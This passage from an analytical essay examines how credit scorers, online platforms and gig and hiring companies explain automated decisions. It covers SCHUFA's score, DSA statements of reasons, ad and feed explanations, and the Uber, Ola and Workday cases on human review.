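| New | New or none | 900 | 36 | 4% |

Of every 1,000 people with an old card, 13 default, compared with 37 of every 1,000 others. But the card makes no difference among people whose accounts are equally old. Old cards seem to predict reliability only because their owners usually have old bank accounts too. If the score already gives points for an old account, extra points for the card would penalise a customer who has been with her bank for 20 years and never wanted a card, and she would not discover the problem by adding up her points.

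Estimating the weights of all the criteria together normally avoids this error, and nothing suggests that SCHUFA made it. But a customer can't check, because she would need the payment records of thousands of other people, not just her own. Stegmüller reports in *SCHUFA* that the company keeps historical payment data for testing its new score but leaves it out of the copies of their data that customers receive.

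Someone else therefore has to check. Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs (SVRV) proposed standards for this in *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring* (2018). A company should have to prove the quality of the features it uses and of its predictions, and the predictions should be about equally good for different social groups. The council also warned against carelessly using a score for other purposes and, as a separate requirement, wanted scores to be understandable. Even before the recent reform, German law required scoring to use scientifically recognised statistical methods. The data protection authorities of the federal states supervise credit agencies, so they are the obvious bodies to examine the weights.

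Public criteria make that examination easier, even if few customers can carry it out themselves. In a well-known medical example from 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained an interpretable model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthma patients in the data had died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. Doctors could see the problem because the model displayed the effect of asthma separately, and they might have missed it in a large neural network.

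SCHUFA's criteria raise similar questions. A 22-year-old told an advice centre that he lost points for having a short history with his bank and at his address, which is normal at his age. The length of a contract can be a proxy for youth, even though age isn't one of the twelve criteria. To find out whether the score is unfair to him, somebody would have to compare how often younger and older people with the same score, say 600, fail to pay. If the younger people pay more reliably, the score underrates them. SCHUFA or a supervisory authority could make this comparison from past records, and he would learn more from the result about whether he deserved his score than he does from the points.

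## General descriptions and standard notices on online platforms

SCHUFA's customers can add up the points behind their new scores. People who use large online platforms get less detail, although software makes far more decisions about them, such as which of their posts stay up, who sees those posts, and which videos and ads they see. The platforms explain these decisions mostly in two inexpensive ways. They publish general descriptions of how a system works as a whole, and they send standard notices, which give everyone in a similar situation the same stock sentence.

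### What the Digital Services Act asks for

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires companies that host users' content to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove, block or demote a post, or suspend an account, because content is illegal or breaks their terms. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) lists what the statement must cover: the kind of restriction, the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation, and how the user can challenge the decision.

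The reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that this standard comes with no benchmark, so the platforms decide how much detail is enough. Suppose Ana tries to sell a lamp on an online marketplace, and the site removes her listing because the photo has another website's watermark. If the site tells her only that she broke its terms, she has to guess what was wrong, but if it mentions the watermark, she can take a new photo or object that the mark is the lamp maker's logo.

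Article 27 covers recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what users see. Platforms must describe the "main parameters" of these systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. They must also explain why some parameters matter more than others, but they needn't list every one, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*. Article 26 goes a little further for advertising. Platforms must let users find out, directly from an ad, the main parameters that determined who would see it.

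The difference between Articles 17 and 27 matters to anyone who depends on an audience. Under Article 17, a platform that demotes a video for breaking its rules must give the creator a statement of reasons. But when the platform's software shows a video to almost nobody because it predicts that few people will watch, the creator gets only the general description in the terms and conditions that Article 27 requires.

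### Twenty-one million statements a day

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. Its figures from early September 2026 show 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Many concern product listings rather than people's opinions. Kieran Maynard's independent site analysing the data, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the total, with Google Shopping alone removing hundreds of millions of listings a month.

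*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed about their decisions for the second half of 2025. The platforms classed 43% of the decisions as fully automated, but they don't all use that label the same way. TikTok described 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram described none that way, although their own transparency reports mention extensive automation. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, even though it often acted almost instantly.

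TikTok also reports that 97.6% of the items its moderation software flags break the rules. If that rate held for the roughly 154 million fully automated decisions it made in the EU over six months, about 3.7 million of them were mistakes. The people affected could correct many of these mistakes if they knew what the software had flagged their content for.

The public statements rarely contain that information. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, studied the database in its first months and found that 99.8% of decisions were based on the platform's own terms rather than on the law. Google Shopping filled the field for the facts of the case with one standard text in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok filled it with a single sentence about "own-initiative investigations" in 98.5%. Facebook and Instagram used two sentences between them, one for content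 and one for accounts. The sentence for content was "This content was determined to violate terms of use."

Little seems to have improved. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) found that the early problems persisted a year after the database opened. For *Record Sufficiency*, a language model assessed 25 recent statements from 25 platforms, and the author checked the results. Eighteen statements had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is tiny and comes almost entirely from one day, but the results agree with those of the larger studies.

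The exception on the stricter reading was a statement about a browser extension that a platform had removed for requesting two permissions it didn't use. The statement named both permissions, so the developer could delete the requests or show that the extension needed them. AliExpress also gave specific reasons in the early data, for instance that a seller had selected the wrong brand name. Platforms can therefore give specific reasons on a large scale, at least about products.

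The database's design may encourage vagueness. Platforms must assign each decision to one of 17 categories, including a catch-all for other violations of their terms. Ranucci and colleagues observe that almost any banned post also violates the terms, so a platform can truthfully choose either the catch-all or a more specific category. The catch-all has its own subcategories for nudity and prohibited goods. It was the most common category in the Commission's September figures.

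These studies cover the public copies, and the notices that users receive may be better. For example, the private notice must explain how to appeal, but the public form has no field for this. Outsiders can't check the private notices, though, and sometimes they can't find the public copy either. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported 30 million removals and other restrictions of users' content made on its own initiative under its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found 170,000 in the database.

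### What users learn from the platforms' own tools

Platforms also offer tools that explain what they recommend. They differ in whether a user learns anything about her own case:

| Tool | What it covers | What a user learns about her own case |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's "Why am I seeing this ad?" | One ad | Some of the advertiser's criteria and, since 2023, some of her own activity |
| Google's My Ad Center | One ad | Broad factors, such as her search terms, her general location or the time of day |
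| TikTok's explanations of recommended videos | One video | Stock reasons, such as "You commented on similar videos" |
| Meta's system cards | A whole ranking system | Nothing |
| X's published ranking code | A whole ranking system | Nothing, unless she also has the trained model and X's data |

#### Facebook's ads

In 2018 Athanasios Andreou and colleagues published a test of Facebook's ad explanations. They recruited 35 people to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw on Facebook and the accompanying explanations. The researchers then bought ads targeted at these people and compared their own targeting criteria with the reasons Facebook gave. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one participant.

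Facebook named only one criterion, even when Andreou and colleagues had used two or three to target an ad. When they combined two criteria of the same type, such as two interests, Facebook named the more common one in all 52 explanations they collected. In 65 campaigns they specified no location, yet every explanation said they might be looking for people in a certain place. They therefore called the explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading.

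The Conversation's *Facebook's transparency efforts hide key reasons for showing ads* describes an ad that researchers aimed at a list of email addresses, adding interests in photography and Facebook as further criteria. When people asked why they were seeing the ad, Facebook told them only that they were interested in Facebook, an interest they shared with 1.3 billion others. This explanation was faithful, since the researchers had used that criterion, but it was barely informative and omitted the email list, which mattered most.

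Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since begun letting advertisers leave the choice of audience largely to its AI, so there are fewer criteria to report. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 ads and their explanations from 201 Facebook users. Of the ads for local businesses, services and events, 67% came with only generic reasons, such as the user's age and residence in the United States.

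A mother who sees an ad for a nursery in her own town will suspect that the explanation is incomplete. It may still describe the advertiser's choices accurately, if the nursery targeted the whole country and let the AI find local parents. But then it omits what the software decided, which is what she wanted to know. Castleman and Korolova couldn't see which advertisers used AI selection, so they offer this only as a likely cause.

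The researchers also tested whether users could act on what they learned. Seventy-four participants clicked "See less" for ads about parenting or weight control, and a week later the researchers found no statistically significant effect. With so few people, they could easily have missed a modest one. The share of parenting ads fell slightly among those who clicked and rose among those who didn't.

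#### TikTok's videos

TikTok later announced a tool that explains why it recommended a particular video. Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* welcomed the tool as a limited step forward, but noted that it gives the same narrow range of reasons as existing ad explanations.

*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) tested TikTok's explanations using automated accounts whose behaviour the researchers controlled. One account had never commented on anything, but TikTok explained 34% of the videos it recommended to that account with "You commented on similar videos". A false explanation like this is worse than Facebook's vague ones, because a user who wanted fewer such videos might search her history for comments she had never made. TikTok may have fixed the fault since then. *Revisiting Algorithmic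 Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that results of this kind are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

Users would need explanations less if they had good controls. In *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective way to tell TikTok to stop showing a topic, but that the option was hard to find. Once their test accounts stopped marking videos, the topic often took over the feed again.

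#### System cards and published code

In June 2023 Meta published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram. Each card describes how one part of the service, such as the main feed, gathers possible posts, predicts how the user will react to them and ranks them. It also gives examples of the signals used. Users can learn from a card that their past comments can affect what they see, but not which comments led to which post. Article 27 requires roughly this level of detail.

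X went further in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and published much of the code behind its recommendations. The software predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in each of several ways, multiplied each probability by a fixed weight, and added up the results:

score = Σ *wₖ* · *pₖ*

Here *pₖ* is the predicted probability of reaction *k*, and *wₖ* is its weight. X also published the weights. A like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369. Suppose the software gave a post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report. The like would add 0.05 and the reply 0.135, but the report would subtract 0.369, for a total of −0.184.

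Researchers and journalists can learn a lot from such a formula and can object to its weights. But a user whose post reached nobody couldn't apply it to her own case, because the probabilities came from a trained model and user data that X didn't publish. She also couldn't confirm that X was still running the published version. In January 2026, X released code for a newer system that relies mostly on a transformer to make predictions from a user's past activity, so the code contains fewer hand-written rules for readers to find.

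### Whether detail helps people cheat

Apart from trade secrecy, platforms justify saying little mainly by arguing that detail helps spammers and others evade the rules, and that ordinary users don't want it.

The worry about evasion is reasonable. If a platform tells a fraudster that it recognised his message by a particular link, he'll change the link. X left some parts out of its 2023 release for this reason. But the DSA already deals with the clearest case, because Article 17 doesn't require a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

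For other users, a platform can explain what was wrong with a post without revealing how it detected the problem. Ana needs to know that the marketplace objects to the watermark, but not which program found it or how faint a watermark the program would have missed. A determined evader can learn much of this anyway by uploading variations and seeing which ones stay up, but most people whose posts are removed won't do that.

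Some evidence suggests that giving people reasons leads them to follow the rules. Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteer moderators explain only some removals. Users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. The moderators may have given explanations more often to people who seemed willing to learn, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations mainly teach people to cheat.

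Vague explanations can also help advertisers conceal how they target people. Facebook seemed to name the most common criterion, so Andreou and colleagues warned that an advertiser could hide a sensitive one by adding another that applies to almost everyone, such as using Facebook on a phone. Facebook replied that its review process aims to catch such advertisers before their ads appear, according to Quartz's *"Why am I seeing this" ad explanations on Facebook are incomplete*. Even if this works, users have to rely on the review because they can't notice the problem themselves.

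Facebook also defended its short explanations by pointing to users who found detailed ones creepy. For example, they preferred being told that they were loyal to a brand to seeing a list of their exact purchases. But the same users wanted explanations to be specific and easy to interpret. Their discomfort may also have been with how much Facebook knew, and hiding that doesn't make it less creepy. A short explanation can still be specific. For example, "Your photo shows another site's watermark" is about as short as the stock sentences in the database.

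A better defence would be that the platform often doesn't know the reason for a decision. A neural network may rate a comment as 97% likely to be harassment without identifying the offending words or the part of the rule they break. The platform could highlight words with LIME or have a language model write an explanation, but would then have to check the result, for instance by deleting the highlighted words and running the network again. This would cost more than sending a stock sentence, but much less than having a person read every comment.

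### Fewer appeals

Companies have little commercial reason to pay for better explanations if empty ones satisfy people almost as well. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the person had five pages, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, and 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explained nothing. People were more careful when the person had 20 pages. Then 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one.

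Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on software that recommended meals. Participants trusted it about as much with an empty explanation as with a real one. The study had only 30 participants. Going by Langer's result, people might also be harder to satisfy when they have more to lose, as with a loan or a blocked account.

A newer study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin does involve high stakes, although imaginary ones. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release, reports that 859 adults in the UK imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. All answers were on seven-point scales. Confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 without an explanation and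 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal changed as follows:

| Explanation | Intention to appeal (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

The general description lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and the account of the person's own case lowered it by 0.93. So most of the effect didn't depend on learning anything about the case. The researchers found that explanations built trust mainly because people felt respected by the court, and they present this as a way to strengthen the legitimacy of AI-assisted courts.

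Respect is valuable in itself, and someone who has lost fairly saves time and money by not appealing. But the results can't show whether the participants were right to become more trusting. Going by the release, they had no way to tell a sound ruling from a mistaken one, and someone a court has wronged should appeal.

An invented example shows why the number of appeals is a poor measure of success. A platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake, and half of the users appeal if they get no explanation. A vague but courteous notice discourages everyone equally. A specific one persuades more of the people who broke the rules and alerts more of those who didn't:

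| Notice | Appeals against the 900 correct removals | Appeals against the 100 mistaken removals | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Vague | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Specific | 270 | 80 | 350 |

Compared with no notice, the vague notice leads users to challenge ten fewer mistakes, while the specific one leads them to challenge thirty more. The platform may regard both as successes because both reduce the number of appeals.

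Disputes under the DSA suggest that many appeals are worth making. The act lets users take a case to an independent body outside the courts. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The error rate for all removals is probably lower, because users who go to that trouble are likely to have stronger cases than most. Some users may also have won by default because the platform didn't supply the content in question.

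The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court dispute settlement body, covers the year to March 2026. In the vast majority of the body's cases about suspended accounts, the platforms were "unable or unwilling" to provide the content it needed for an independent review. Users can also have trouble presenting their side. In October 2025 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram didn't let people add explanations or evidence when they appealed.

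A regulator could test whether notices help by having independent reviewers check a random sample of removed posts for mistaken removals. It could then count how many of the users affected by those mistakes had appealed and got their posts back. If that number rose after a platform rewrote its notices, the new wording would be an improvement, even if people trusted the platform less after reading it.

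## Human review for drivers and job applicants

A company can have an employee review its software's decisions instead of explaining them better. The employee can make the final decision before anything happens to the driver or applicant. Article 22 of the GDPR then no longer applies, and neither does the duty to explain that depends on it. Or the company can let the software decide and have an employee review the case if the driver or applicant complains. Either kind of review can catch mistakes that no explanation would reveal, but a company can also use an employee's signature to avoid its duties.

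### Review and formal approval

According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities require human review to be more than a symbolic gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that the reviewer must consider all the relevant data.

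If any of this is missing, the human review is only a formal approval. An employee can't change the decision if they have to follow the software's recommendation, and has no reason to change it if the recommendation is all they see. Employees also need enough time, and someone who reviews 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

Uber's fraud software looks for drivers who repeatedly cancel rides within a short time. Suppose a driver cancels six rides in an hour because the app keeps directing him down a closed road. An employee who reads only the log sees the same six cancellations and will probably confirm the software's finding. If she phones the driver, she can learn about the road and check whether it was closed.

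### Uber and Ola in court

Four drivers received messages saying that Uber had closed their accounts for fraud. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialised team then investigated, and that closing an account required two employees to agree. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola Uber judgments*, call this the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

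On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of Uber's two employees more closely. They belonged to a risk team in Kraków, Poland, and worked from signals that the software generated with dozens of rules. Uber couldn't show how they had influenced the decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to close an account permanently. In its messages to three of the drivers, Uber didn't even say what they had done wrong. For these three, the court found nothing to suggest that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Biber's *Between Humans and Machines*, 2024), and it treated the decisions as automated.

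The remaining driver lost, as Uber had held an interview before closing the account and the court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible. Uber's message to this driver was also the only one that described the driver's conduct. The court ruled on data rights and did not decide whether any of the four had committed fraud, so the interview shows that a person took part in the decision but not that the decision was right.

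Across three judgments that day, the court also counted routine processes at Uber and Ola as automated decisions. Biber lists ride assignment, price calculation, drivers' ratings and scores that estimate how likely a driver is to commit fraud. The companies had to disclose which factors they took into account and how much these weighed "at an aggregated level". A driver would learn little about his own case from overall weights alone, but the court also required enough information for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Both companies pleaded trade secrets, and the court replied that they could protect those by withholding only some of the information.

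Metikoš calls the rulings a partial victory. He criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to decisions without meaningful human involvement, because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. Under the court's narrower reading, a company can avoid having to explain its software by showing that its reviewers were meaningfully involved. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment in December 2023 reduced this problem for decisions that rest heavily on a score.

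After the appeal ruling, Uber gave two drivers more information about its human review but nothing about the factors or logic of its software, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. ADCU, a drivers' union, backed the case and so isn't neutral, but *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record by the EU agency Eurofound, confirms the outcome. In October 2023 the District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for every further day it failed to comply.

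### The fine of August 2026

A larger case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers in the country. The complaint eventually covered 171 drivers. CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority because Uber has headquarters in Amsterdam. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022.

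Its findings concern two kinds of deactivation. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, at first temporarily, then permanently if the ratings stayed low. These decisions violated Article 22 because they involved what CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes as a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority also found that Uber violated Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. Newman (2026), in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations*, reports that drivers knew too little about the reasons for the decisions to challenge them properly.

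Uber disputes much of this. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, the company says its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes Uber's statement that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Uber says it now has human reviews and lets drivers appeal, and the authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

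Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, since the company deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, which works out to about €6.5 million per driver. But the count of 126 covers a single year and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority hasn't published a total. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of the company's 2025 revenue, less than half the legal maximum of 4%.

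The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October, confirms that Uber has appealed and that no court has given a final judgment, which could take years. Uber may overturn part of the finding if it can prove that employees made the permanent decisions, but after the 2023 ruling it will need to show what those employees did.

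The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". A driver has that complaint under Article 22 whether he inflated his fares or took a detour around an accident. So even if the fine stands, the 171 drivers won't learn from it whether Uber was right to suspect them.

### Decisions that come too fast for review

No one can review every fare and ride offer the way an employee can read the files of 126 drivers, although fares and offers may affect drivers' incomes just as much. In a class action, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation also violate Article 22. Its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of the Dutch drivers in its data ended up earning less per hour, at an average loss of €7,508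 a year. The foundation commissioned the estimate and calls it provisional. No court has ruled on the claims.

If the foundation wins, Uber couldn't solve the problem by having somebody approve each fare. It could let employees review complaints about particular trips, but a driver whose fares are a little too low all year may never notice a trip to complain about. For decisions like these, people need tests of the system's overall results, such as comparing what different drivers earn for similar trips.

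### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, removes much of the advantage of adding a nominal human reviewer, because its right to an explanation covers decisions that software supports as well as those it takes. It protects self-employed people as well as employees. If a platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Drivers can also talk to a contact person who has the training and authority to discuss the facts.

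Under Article 10, a person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account. This goes further than a right to complain afterwards, which doesn't restore the income a driver lost while suspended. But a platform needs to block a driver suspected of assaulting a passenger within minutes, so it would have to keep qualified staff on duty around the clock. A company of Uber's size can surely afford that, but a small courier service may not be able to.

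A driver who disagrees can ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that isn't possible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it. Few other laws on explanation require a company to take such steps after a mistake.

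The rights to an explanation and review don't apply to people who count as "business users" under an older EU regulation on online intermediaries, which has its own, weaker rules on giving reasons. Platforms may argue that self-employed drivers fall into this group. It isn't clear that Uber's drivers do, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service and not just an online one.

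Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. They often miss such deadlines, and a driver in a country that has missed this one generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. She would have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law. Since 2021, for example, Spain has required companies to tell workers' representatives how algorithms affect working conditions, but this rule doesn't entitle an individual driver to the reasons for a suspension.

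Campaigners want platforms to publish more than the directive requires. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, from March 2026, recommends a public register of every algorithm that affects how a company treats its workers. The table compares this with the directive and with what Uber provided in the disputed cases:

| | Privacy International | Platform Work Directive | Uber in the disputed cases |
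|---|---|---|---|
| General account | Public register in plain language | Written information for workers and their representatives | General statements in a privacy notice |
| Weight of the factors | Anything from "high, medium or low" to exact weights | Main parameters and their relative importance | Withheld as a trade secret |
| Sources of the data | Named for each input, with checks on accuracy | Categories of data | Not disclosed for the fraud decisions |
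| Reviewers | Their authority and their training | Must have the training and authority to override | Described as a two-person check, without proof of its influence |

Uber says its practice has improved since, and it may be right. The information in the last row of the table would have been decisive in 2023. If a company publishes how often its reviewers disagree with the software and what they are allowed to do about it, drivers can find this out without going to an appeal court.

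Privacy International also accepts that some models use inputs nobody can describe in ordinary words. It wants companies using such models to admit this, explain how they built the tool and how they check its results for bias, and perhaps give examples of similar inputs that led to different outputs. This is more honest than making up a reason, but a driver who has lost his account still needs to know what the company thinks he did.

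### Video interviews and automated rejections

HireVue sells employers software that screens job applicants by scoring their video answers to questions. The scores used to depend partly on facial movements. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the practice, and in January 2021 HireVue announced it had dropped facial analysis. It said the analysis added little to its predictions and wasn't worth the concern it caused.

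A better explanation wouldn't have dealt with that concern. If an applicant had learned, accurately, that her eyebrows lowered her score by six points, she couldn't have disputed the measurement, and she still wouldn't have known what eyebrows have to do with the job. HireVue removed the factor because people outside the company objected to the whole method, which they could do without seeing anyone's score.

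In 2022 HireVue published a general explainability statement about how it develops and tests its assessments and what data they use. An applicant can learn from it that the software evaluates what she says, but not why her answers scored badly. HireVue also stresses that employers make the hiring decisions, which is true for the applicants they hire but can be misleading for those they reject.

Suppose Ana is one of 500 applicants for a job. Software scores them all, and a recruiter interviews the top 20. The recruiter may consider those 20 carefully and overrule the software's ranking, but if Ana comes 21st, no one looks at her application. The company can truthfully say that a person chose the new employee, even though software alone rejected 480 applicants.

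Rejected applicants have few ways to find out whether this happened, but the timing can be a clue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in California, arguing that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers control their own hiring.

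In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the main claims proceed. She found it plausible that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, because its software allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others. If they had, Workday could be liable as their agent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections in the period concerned. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate.

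Mobley's case depends less on the reasons for any one rejection than on a pattern that even a faithful explanation of his own rejections wouldn't have revealed. Workday and its customers can compare results by age, and the lawsuit gives the applicants a way to demand the data.

### When the vendor has the records

*Right to explanation* points out that Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty to explain on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In Ana's case, that is the employer. The employer knows how many people it wanted to interview and what the recruiter did, but the vendor has the model, and the employer may have received only Ana's score.

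Even the vendor may be unable to reconstruct what happened. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes decisions that pass through several companies' software. Their systems often log a model's inputs and outputs, but not its version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the threshold in force. Suppliers also update their models. If Ana complains in autumn about a rejection in spring, the employer could run her application again, get a different score and be unable to tell whether the spring score was a mistake or the model has changed.

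If the vendor processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf, the GDPR requires their contract to oblige the vendor to help with requests like Ana's, but the vendor can't hand over records that nobody kept. The AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to build in logging and to tell their customers how to interpret the output, though these rules have been postponed to December 2027.

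The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in lending by holding that SCHUFA's score could itself be the decision. The same reasoning might apply to a hiring vendor if employers draw strongly on its scores. But SCHUFA collects its own data and calculates scores for its own business, while a hiring vendor can say it only follows each employer's instructions. Judge Lin rejected a version of that defence under American discrimination law, at least for the early stage of the case. It is unclear whether a European court would also reject it when applying the duty to explain.

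Before they buy a hiring system, employers can require the vendor to store the input, model version, score and threshold for every applicant, and to rerun old cases on request. The employer can then test a stated reason before giving it to the applicant. If a vendor refuses, employers should probably buy from someone else, because they would be taking responsibility for decisions they can't check.

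### When review corrects mistakes

A reviewer is most useful when she can get information that the software didn't have. The driver can tell her about the closed road, and Ana can tell a loan officer about the permanent job she starts next month. If the reviewer has only the software's record and its explanation, she has to find mistakes by judging whether the reasons look sensible, and experiments on explanations suggest that people probably don't do this well.

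Suppose a platform closes accounts with an average rating below 4.6, and a driver has 4.5. An employee who only confirms that 4.5 is below 4.6 changes the decision's legal status but nothing else about it. To review the decision properly, she would have to read the individual ratings, discard those that blame the driver for traffic or high prices, and consider whether some customers mark him down for his accent. She would also need the authority to keep him on at 4.5.

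Some drivers who have committed fraud will invent excuses, and a company may worry that soft-hearted reviewers will let them back. But reviewers can check many excuses against trip data, and the platform can keep watching the accounts of drivers who return. Reviewers also have prejudices, and different reviewers may treat similar drivers differently, so a company has to check their decisions as well as the software's.

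The rate at which reviewers overrule the software can be a misleading measure of how well they check its decisions. Suppose the software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud, 100 of them wrongly. Careless reviewers who restore 100 accounts at random will clear about 10 innocent drivers and 90 guilty ones. Careful reviewers who phone the drivers might also restore 100 accounts, 70 of them belonging to innocent people. Both groups overrule the software in 10% of cases. A rate near zero is a clearer sign of poor review, unless the company has good evidence that its software is hardly ever wrong.

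Airports have a better way to test luggage screeners. Their machines occasionally add the image of a weapon to an X-ray of an ordinary bag, and supervisors record whether the screener notices. A platform could similarly mix closed cases in which it knows the software was wrong into its reviewers' work, showing them the original evidence but not the outcome. If the reviewers approve most of the software's decisions in those cases too, their signatures shouldn't exempt the company from any duty to explain.
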